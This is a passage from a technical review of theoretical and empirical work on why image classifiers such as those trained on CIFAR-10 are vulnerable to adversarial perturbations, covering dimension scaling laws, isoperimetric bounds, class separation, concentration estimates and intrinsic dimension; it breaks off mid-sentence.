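Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same law for deep networks. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each entry combines contributions from every path between one input value and the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. A larger network has more paths, but its initial weights are smaller by just enough to compensate. The sum therefore grows as $\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the details of the architecture.

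The proof makes several assumptions:

- The weights are random, with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Each unit blocks half of its inputs, regardless of the weights.
- No path passes through the same layer twice.
- Every input value connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes.

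These assumptions hold well for an untrained convolutional network, but training breaks the ones about the weights. The proof also doesn't cover networks with residual connections, such as WideResNets, in which signals can skip layers. For trained networks, the law is therefore a prediction that needs testing.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the law by enlarging CIFAR-10 images. They copied pixels to make versions 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide. The largest have 196,608 input values, 64 times as many as the originals, but contain no new information. If the law holds, their gradient sum should be eight times as large. They trained one convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training, keeping the number of weights the same.

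After ordinary training, the gradient sum still grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and the networks became more vulnerable as the images got larger, although their standard accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where standard accuracy began to fall. Networks with the same standard accuracy were then about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if adversarial training had made them shrink each image back to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it.

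The attack in this experiment could change each value by only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a colour step. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is nearly 40 times larger. The linear approximation works best for tiny changes, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the law at the usual budget. A separate test used CIFAR-10 at its original size, with a budget of about 1.3 colour steps. The average gradient size almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was in that test, whichever of several training methods the team used.

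Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability comes from the classifiers, not the images. Their experiment supports this, because a classifier could average each block of copied pixels and be exactly as robust as it was before the pixels were copied. Networks with random initial weights don't average blocks, and ordinary training evidently doesn't make them do so. The gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, by an amount that grew with $\sqrt n$. The networks may fall back towards their initial behaviour away from the training images.

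### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The theorems about every possible classifier use the geometry of the input space instead of the network's weights. They rely on isoperimetric inequalities, which give the least a set can grow when all points within a certain distance of it are added. In a high-dimensional space, adding the points within even a short distance can make the set cover almost the whole space.

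Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change, and still found errors. On average, the nearest error PGD found was 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

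To explain this, they asked how far away the errors could possibly be. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. An isoperimetric inequality shows that these errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. But on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points lie close to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so a cap that contains 1% of the surface begins only $2.33/\sqrt n$ above the equator. In general, for an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

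$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. With an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072. To double the distance, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this problem, and all came close to the limit. But the limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A small network with a design suited to spheres learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples.

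*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the argument to any space with concentration, such as an evenly filled sphere or cube. Concentration means that every large enough set lies close to almost every point. In such a space, no classifier with a constant error rate, even 1%, can be robust once the dimension is high enough.

On the spheres, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors. This does not hold on CIFAR-10, where Mądry's network makes more errors on unmodified images than the ordinary WideResNet but is far more robust.

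Gilmer and colleagues found a similar mismatch on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so a set of errors can lie far out along a direction in which they vary a lot. A sphere extends equally in all directions, and its geometry limits robustness much more severely.

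### The theorem for the cube, with CIFAR-10's numbers

A similar argument works even if the classifier makes no errors. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) considered how close an image must be to any region with a different label. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every image is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube of volume 1. If the images of class $c$ filled the cube evenly, their density would be 1 everywhere. Shafahi and colleagues write $U_c$ for the class's highest density, which is very high when the class is tightly clustered.

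Their proof has four steps:

1. Choose a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The regions with other labels then fill at least half.
2. Add every point within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of those other regions. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the enlarged set leaves out a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
3. An image of class $c$ is safe only if it lies in the volume left out. Anywhere else, the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be made to do so with a change of at most $\varepsilon$.
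4. The share of the class inside that volume is at most the volume times the peak density $U_c$.

A random image of class $c$ is therefore misclassified or open to attack with a probability of at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent instead of $\pi$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) identified this as a typo and took the correct exponent from the proof.

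Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. With that budget, the safe volume is at most about seven millionths of the cube. If the images of a class filled the cube evenly, an attacker could fool any classifier on practically all of them.

The bound stays above zero only while $U_c$ is below about $1.5\times10^5$. (The misprinted exponent would give about $2\times10^9$.) This may sound like a generous limit, but densities multiply across dimensions. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, it allows an average factor of only 1.004 per dimension over a uniform density. Imagine a class of pure random noise with one restriction: each colour value avoids one of its 256 levels. Its peak density would be

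$$\left(\frac{256}{255}\right)^{3072}\approx 1.7\times10^{5},$$

which is already too high for the theorem to guarantee a single adversarial example. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the limit on $U_c$ is only about 7.

Photographs are much more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space real classes occupy by drawing a box around the images of each class in three collections of seeds, food and computer-generated pictures. At 32 × 32 pixels, even the classes with the largest boxes had an implied peak density of more than $10^{880}$. The study didn't include CIFAR-10, but its photographs would have to be extraordinarily different from these images for the theorem to apply.

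Shafahi and colleagues recognised that images might lie on thin surfaces within the cube, where the density is infinite. They suggested adding random noise to each pixel, which gives the class some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This doesn't help much at the usual perturbation budgets. If the noise changes each pixel by at most 8/255 up or down, a dimension in which the images hardly vary still contributes a factor of about 16 to the density, while the theorem allows an average factor of only 1.004 per dimension.

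The ℓ∞ version is weaker still. It uses the same formula with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, or 0.031, which gives a limit on the safe volume that is five times the volume of the whole cube. A sharper version takes into account that, with ten classes, a class may receive only about a tenth of the cube. This version requires a peak density below about 11.5, while any class that fits into a tenth of the cube has a peak density of at least 10.

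A better proof would not fix this. Suppose a classifier looks at one colour value and chooses a label according to whether it is above or below one half. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can always shift that value far enough to change the label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change the label only if the value is already within 0.031 of one half, so about 94% of the cube cannot be attacked this way. For this classifier, the isoperimetric inequality gives almost exactly the right volume.

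### A bound from generated images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generative model produces the images, rather than that images fill the cube. The model draws a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and turns it into an image $g(z)$. Every image classifier therefore also divides the space of these lists into classes, and the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions applies there. If no class makes up more than half of the images, most lists are close to another list whose image has a different label.

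It remains to convert a distance between lists into a distance between images. If changing a list by a distance $t$ never changes the image by more than $Lt$, the share of images that have an adversarial example within a distance $\eta$ is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

With $\eta=2L$, this is 83%. The important factors are how smoothly the generator turns lists into images and how $L$ compares with the typical length of an image, which depends on $d$. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

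Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with $d=100$ to CIFAR-10, estimated its smoothness, and compared the bound with the robustness of real classifiers. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have an adversarial example, as a fraction of the typical length of an image. The third column counts only adversarial examples that the generator can produce.

| Classifier | Error rate | Generated images only | Any change |
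|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for any classifier | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG, a convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For images from this generator, which only approximates CIFAR-10, no classifier can keep all adversarial examples farther away than a tenth of an image's length. The measured distance was 500 times smaller than this bound for the ordinary WideResNet and 50 times smaller for the one with adversarial training, so the bound leaves most of these networks' vulnerability unexplained. The true limit may be well below the bound, since Fawzi and colleagues thought their estimate of the generator's smoothness was too cautious.

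They also proved a result that gives a better idea of how much the networks themselves contribute. Any classifier can be modified to give each new image the label that the original classifier gives to the closest image the generator can produce. The modified classifier gives the same answers on generated images as before, and fooling it with an arbitrary change takes at least half the distance needed when the attacker must stay among generated images. For the ordinary WideResNet, this would raise the last number in the table from 0.0002 to about 0.003, a 15-fold increase with no loss of accuracy on generated images. The geometry of these images evidently doesn't force a network to be as fragile as the ordinary WideResNet.

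The same approach helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers rarely disagree on generated images, for most of these images some small change fools both.

### Enlarged digits and larger photographs

To isolate the effect of dimension, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the input dimension by $b^2$ and the ℓ2 length of every image by $b$. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits can be fooled on a given share of images by perturbations of ℓ2 length at most $\varepsilon$, then every classifier of the enlarged digits can be fooled on at least the same share by perturbations of length at most $b\varepsilon$. The converse is also true.

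The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. A classifier for small digits can enlarge its input and pass it to a classifier for large digits. Enlarging multiplies the length of a change by $b$, so if every small-digit classifier is vulnerable to changes of length $\varepsilon$, every large-digit classifier must be vulnerable to changes of length $b\varepsilon$. For the converse, a large-digit classifier can average each block of pixels and pass the result to a small-digit classifier. The best achievable robustness, relative to the length of the image, is therefore the same at every size, however high the input dimension.

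Ordinary networks nevertheless became less robust as the digits grew. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The perturbation needed to fool them roughly doubled in size from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 × 112. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same pattern with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. In both experiments, adding dimensions without adding information made ordinary networks less robust, and adversarial training largely removed this effect.

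Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Input dimension therefore cannot explain why CIFAR-10 is so much harder to defend than MNIST.

They attributed the difference to the complexity of the images. In their view, CIFAR-10 classes are less tightly clustered than digits, which lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier. The comparison doesn't establish this, because they did not measure $U_c$ and the datasets differ in other ways. For instance, digits are almost entirely black and white, so small changes in brightness matter little. The networks of 2018 were also far below any limit on CIFAR-10, because the best robust accuracy at 8/255 has since risen by about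 30 points on the same test images.

Copying pixels raises the dimension artificially, because a real photograph gains detail at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures from their three collections to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they trained 16 combinations of network and defence and measured how large a change an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

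Attacks became easier as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for computer-generated pictures. The square-root law predicts a factor of 39 for ordinary networks. The measured drop was smaller, perhaps because most of these networks had adversarial training. Classes also became more tightly clustered at higher resolution, which should in principle make robust classification easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the geometry, the images or the networks cause the trend. For CIFAR-10, the result suggests that small images help the defender.

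### When a robust classifier must exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the images must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its images lie in a very small volume, which is what "tightly clustered" means here. Concentration in the theorems above is almost the opposite, because there a spread-out class leaves nearly every point close to a boundary.

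Their first theorem gives a necessary condition. Scale the images so that none is longer than 1, and suppose some classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta$ under every ℓ2 change of length $\varepsilon$. Then at least one class has a share of at least $1-\delta$ of its images inside a set $S$ with

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe images must lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region's boundary, and in a high-dimensional space, removing even a thin outer layer removes nearly all the volume. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1.74, which scales to 0.031, the factor $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ is about $10^{-42}$. The classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured occupy far smaller volumes than this.

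The second theorem also requires the classes to be well separated, because two tightly clustered classes could occupy the same small volume. Suppose each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of its images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its images lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate under attack of at most $\delta+\gamma$.

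When the sets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the classifier gives label $k$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$. These enlarged sets do not overlap, and a change of length $\varepsilon$ cannot move an image in $S_k$ out of its enlarged set. If some of the sets are closer together, the construction leaves out the overlapping parts, which adds at most $\gamma$ to the classifier's error under such changes.

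Pal and colleagues give an example with data on a sphere, a setting Shafahi and colleagues had also studied. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point $P$, and its density rises without limit towards $P$. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the peak density is infinite, Shafahi's theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee here. Yet a single flat cut between the classes is a robust classifier in any number of dimensions. The distances of the first class from $P$ are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can reach the cut from only a tenth of that class. In high dimensions, nearly all of the other class is much farther from the cut.

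A high input dimension therefore does not make adversarial examples inevitable. But the second theorem guarantees only that a robust classifier exists, and gives no general method for finding one from a limited number of training images. To apply the theorem to CIFAR-10, researchers have to measure whether images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart.

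## Measurements of the CIFAR-10 images

Twice the usual budget of 8/255 is 16 colour steps, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several teams have measured whether CIFAR-10 images of different classes are farther apart than that, and estimated how robust the best possible classifier could be.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

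| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54 colour steps apart, more than three times the required distance. No test image is within 55 steps of a training image from another class.

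A single picture that appears twice with different labels would reduce the smallest distance to zero. Yang and colleagues excluded one such pair from SVHN's 73,257 training images, along with one very noisy picture. From Restricted ImageNet, they excluded three pictures that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, as well as two noisy ones. They report no exclusions for CIFAR-10. A mislabelled photograph there distorts this measurement only if a nearly identical photograph has the correct label.

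The proof that a robust classifier exists takes three lines. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of class $i$, and give $x$ the label with the smallest distance. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, then for an image $x$ of class $y$, any other class $j$ and any change $\delta$ smaller than $r$:

1. $d_y(x)=0$ and $d_j(x)\ge 2r$, because $x$ belongs to class $y$.
2. Adding $\delta$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$, by the triangle inequality.
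3. Therefore $d_y(x+\delta)<r<d_j(x+\delta)$, and the label is still $y$.

Changing a CIFAR-10 training image by 8 steps leaves it within 8 steps of its own class and at least 46 steps from every other class.

This classifier needs a stored copy of every image it will have to classify, with the correct label. The proof doesn't show that it would classify a new photograph correctly. A check by Yang and colleagues illustrates this problem. They gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and measured again. The smallest distances fell to 0.125 and 0.098, still well above 0.063, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the training images exists even when the labels are random. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, which is enough to make the ℓ∞ distance large.

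A test image is on average 0.479 away from the nearest training image of another class, and 0.475 away when the labels are random. Random labels put about nine in ten training images into another class, so 0.475 is roughly the average distance to the nearest training image of any class. A test image is therefore typically about 15 times the perturbation budget away from even the nearest training image, and the nearest image of a wrong class is almost as close as the nearest image overall.

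*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn. The proof uses a family of artificial two-class tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on these tasks. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family, about the same as guessing. In each task, the sign of one input value determines the label, but an attacker can reverse that sign. The label can also be determined from input values that are robust to attack, but the rule for doing so differs from task to task, and the training examples contain too little information to learn it. Robust classifiers may be much easier to learn for photographs than for these tasks, but the separation between classes isn't enough to show that.

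Yang and colleagues also showed that an ordinary type of network can represent a classifier that is robust on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They deliberately trained a WideResNet-40-10 on those images, using a variant of adversarial training. It classified 100.00% of them correctly, and 99.99% under attack at a budget of 0.031. When they trained the same architecture by the same method without the test images, it classified 83.87% correctly, and 41.75% under attack.

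Separation also does not explain why CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Twice that budget is 0.6, not far below the smallest distance of 0.737. The margin was smaller for the digits than for the photographs, but the network trained on the digits was much more robust.

### Pairs that force an error

If a cat image and a horse image are close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same image, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this fact to derive a minimum error rate for all classifiers. They link each image of one class to every image of the other that lies within twice the attacker's budget, and then find the largest possible number of linked pairs that share no image. Suppose there are 2,000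 images in each class and 100 such pairs. Every classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong under attack, so its error rate is at least 100/4,000, or 2.5%. They use optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, to prove that some classifier reaches this limit.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, 3 and 7 (cats and horses in the usual numbering). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum error rate stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. The method therefore allows 100% robust accuracy on these two classes at the usual budget. Defences of the time had worked only up to about 0.1. At 8/255, the best networks today still fail on about a quarter of the test images, although they have to choose among ten classes rather than two.

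The ℓ2 results are more informative because the limit rises above zero sooner. A ResNet-18 with adversarial training distinguished cats from horses with 97% accuracy on unmodified images, but under attack it made more errors than the limit makes unavoidable, and its training no longer converged at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget to force random guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. By this measure, the photographs are better separated than the digits, which again is the opposite of what we would expect if the explanation were distance.

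Both measurements use a finite sample. With millions more photographs, some cats and horses would surely be closer together. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that such pairs must be rare, since they found none when comparing the test images with the training images.

### Estimates of the best possible robustness

Real classifiers make some errors even without an attacker, and an attacker can exploit them by moving nearby, correctly classified images into the misclassified region. The isoperimetric theorems rely on this argument, but they assume a convenient shape for the data. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the images themselves instead. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images, say 5%, and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget of it. A classifier that made all its errors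 in this region would be the most robust one with a 5% error rate.

Nobody can search every possible region, so they used a simple family of them:

1. Rank the training images by how close each is to its 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Group the images from the most crowded areas into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the number of images in the boxes until the region holds the required share.
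4. Enlarge the region by the budget and count the test images inside it.

With 40 boxes and perturbations of up to 8/255, a region holding 5.94% of the test images grew to hold 18.13%. A classifier with about 6% standard error could therefore have a robust accuracy of about 82%. Mądry's network had a standard error of 12.70%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a larger region to make the comparison fairer. That region held 14.22% of the images before enlargement and 29.21% after. Mądry's network misclassified 52.96% of the images under attack, so concentration could account for only about half of these errors.

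The true upper limit on robustness may be higher than this estimate, which comes from the best region the search found. A better search might find a region that endangers fewer images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found such a region by searching those that lie on one side of a flat cut, and it estimates the limit at about 90% even for a classifier with 8% standard error.

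Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that all these searches ignore the labels. In their example, two classes form two round clouds of points. The region that endangers the fewest points is at the edge of one cloud farthest from the other class, where no sensible classifier would make errors. A realistic limit should be based on errors in the regions where classifiers actually make them.

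They therefore required the error region to contain images that people find ambiguous. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, had collected many people's labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. From these, Zhang and Evans calculate an image's label uncertainty as

$$1-p_{\text{label}}+\max_{\text{other}}p_{\text{other}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of people who chose that class. If 70% of people call a picture labelled "cat" a cat and 25% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that robust networks misclassified had an average of 0.17 to 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in the error region. They also replaced the boxes around the safe images with cubes around the errors, and placed the cubes one at a time.

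The table sets the estimates beside trained networks, all at 8/255.

| Estimate or network | Standard error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 70.8% |
| Limit, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Limit, Zhang and Evans, without labels | 4.8% | 92.4% |
| Limit, Zhang and Evans, with labels | about 8% | about 82% |
| Limit, Zhang and Evans, with labels | 4.9% | 91.0% |
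| Mądry's network (2017) | 12.9% | 44.0% |
| Gowal's network (2020) | 8.9% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson's network (2024) | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Wu's vision transformer (2025) | 4.2% | 75.0% |

At an error rate of about 5%, the better search raised the limit by more than 10 percentage points, and the label requirement then lowered it by only 1.4. At an error rate of 8%, the label requirement lowered the limit more, from about 90% to about 82%.

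In 2021 the best network was about 16 points below the limit for its standard error rate. Today's best is still about 16 points below its limit, because its standard error rate is lower and the limit rises as that rate falls. The gap is smaller under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where Zhang and Evans put the limit at 91.7% for a standard error of about 5%, and Wu's network reaches 86.06%.

The version with labels is more realistic, but its threshold of 0.17 comes from existing networks, so a future classifier that made different errors could exceed the limit. Zhang and Evans suggested that ambiguous images may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but one of their experiments gives this little support. When they let Carmon's network decline to answer on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would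 have risen only to 60.7% even if the attacker had succeeded on all of those images. Nearly all the images on which an attack succeeds have labels that people mostly agree on.

### Intrinsic dimension

Photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images, a fact that none of these measurements uses. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent directions in which it varies. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in three-dimensional space, and one could discover this by examining a small patch of the sheet. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 from the distances between neighbouring images.

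In $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside by about $2^d$. Most neighbours are then near the outer edge, and in high dimensions they are all at almost the same distance. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ be the ℓ2 distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimated dimension $\hat d$ then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{\ln(s_k/s_1)+\ln(s_k/s_2)+\dots+\ln(s_k/s_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

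Suppose an image has its three nearest neighbours at distances 9, 9.5 and 10. The logarithms of 10/9 and 10/9.5 are 0.105 and 0.051. Their average is 0.078, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.078, or about 13. With neighbours at 5, 7.5 and 10, it would be about 2. To get one estimate for the whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the mean logarithms of all the images and then invert the result.

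| Neighbours used | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 input values) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 input values) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |

The method assumes that images lie on a smooth surface and are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, but nobody knows how far this is true of photographs. To test the method, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, from a model in which only ten numbers could vary, and the estimates came out near 10. The value for CIFAR-10 is uncertain, since the estimate doubles between the first column and the last, but every estimate is less than 1% of the input dimension.

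A surface with 26 dimensions has no volume in a space with 3,072, so the theorem for the cube does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. But about 3,000 directions lead off the surface at every photograph, and an attacker can use them even though ordinary training images contain almost no information about what a classifier should do there. This is consistent with Fawzi's results, in which an attacker could fool the ordinary WideResNet with a change about 30 times smaller when the altered image did not have to be one the generator could produce.

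Intrinsic dimension also affects how many training images a classifier needs. In theory, the number needed to learn a boundary between two classes can grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the input dimension. Pope and colleagues tested this with generated images of basenjis and beagles. As they raised the number of free values from 16 to 128, a ResNet-18 needed more training images to reach the same standard accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. They did not attack these networks, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about robust accuracy.

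CIFAR-10's higher intrinsic dimension is a plausible reason why it is harder than MNIST. The distances between classes would not predict this difference. Intrinsic dimension can't be the whole reason, because networks are much less robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the estimate for CIFAR-100 is slightly lower (23, with 20 neighbours).

### The June 2026 study of input dimension

Real photographs contain noise, so they do not lie exactly on a thin surface. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore measured how much volume image classes occupy, in order to test the theorems' assumptions directly. They considered CIFAR-10 unsuitable because its images are too small to show what happens as resolution rises, and built three collections from larger pictures:

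- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the classifier has to name the generator.

Every CIFAR-10 image was shrunk to several sizes. At each size, each class was enclosed in a box with sides along the directions in which the class varies. The volume of the box was written as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension, so a larger $\lambda$ means a more tightly clustered class. The table gives the average $\lambda$ over classes.

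| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

In these units, the theorem for the cube requires $\lambda$ below about 0.004 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, but the lowest value for any class at 32 × 32 was 0.66. The boxes may be somewhat too small because of how the images were made. The calculation requires more images than input values, so the team had to make at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and altered copies of these can't show every way a seed might look. But the theorem would apply only if this kind of error had changed $\lambda$ by a factor of more than 150.

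Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are also far enough apart, a question they consider generally intractable for real images.

Their attacks on larger pictures, described above for the most robust networks, covered 192 networks in all. For undefended convolutional networks on the food and computer-generated pictures, the mean squared change needed to fool the network fell by a factor of about 8 to 130 as the pictures went from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The square-root law predicts a factor of 39. Forcing one particular wrong label took a larger change than forcing just any wrong label, but the difference also shrank as the pictures grew.

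The networks and their training seem more likely than geometry to explain why attacks became easier, because ordinary networks showed the same trend when CIFAR-10 images were enlarged with their content unchanged.

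## Measurements of trained classifiers

One explanation of adversarial examples is that attackers exploit the roughly 3,000 directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, because training leaves a network's behaviour there more or less arbitrary. A manifold is a smooth surface with few dimensions inside a larger space, so researchers call this the off-manifold account.

### Directions that the training images leave free

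*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains how small perturbations can fool a linear classifier, whose decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) is flat. Suppose two classes differ along one direction and hardly vary along a second. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction changes few predicted labels, because almost no image lies far enough along it to end up on the wrong side. But the tilt brings the boundary closer to nearly every image, so a smaller perturbation can push the image across.

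If the images follow a normal distribution with variance $v$ along the informative direction and $v_z$ along the flat one, a tilt from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the labels of a share

$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\Big)-\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\Big)\right].$$

With $v=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, so accuracy on ordinary images would barely change. An image one unit out along the informative direction starts 0.99 from the boundary and ends up 0.16 from it, so an attacker could change its label with a perturbation about a sixth as large. Tanay and Griffin found strong tilting in real linear classifiers trained with too little regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

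Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, extended the argument to curved surfaces and any classifier. To be robust, a classifier must be correct on the images and also everywhere within the perturbation budget of them, a region that has the full 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial training checks the network only within small balls around the training images. Suppose those images formed a regular grid on a flat surface with $k$ dimensions, just dense enough for the balls to cover the surface. In an input space of $n$ dimensions, the balls would fill at most

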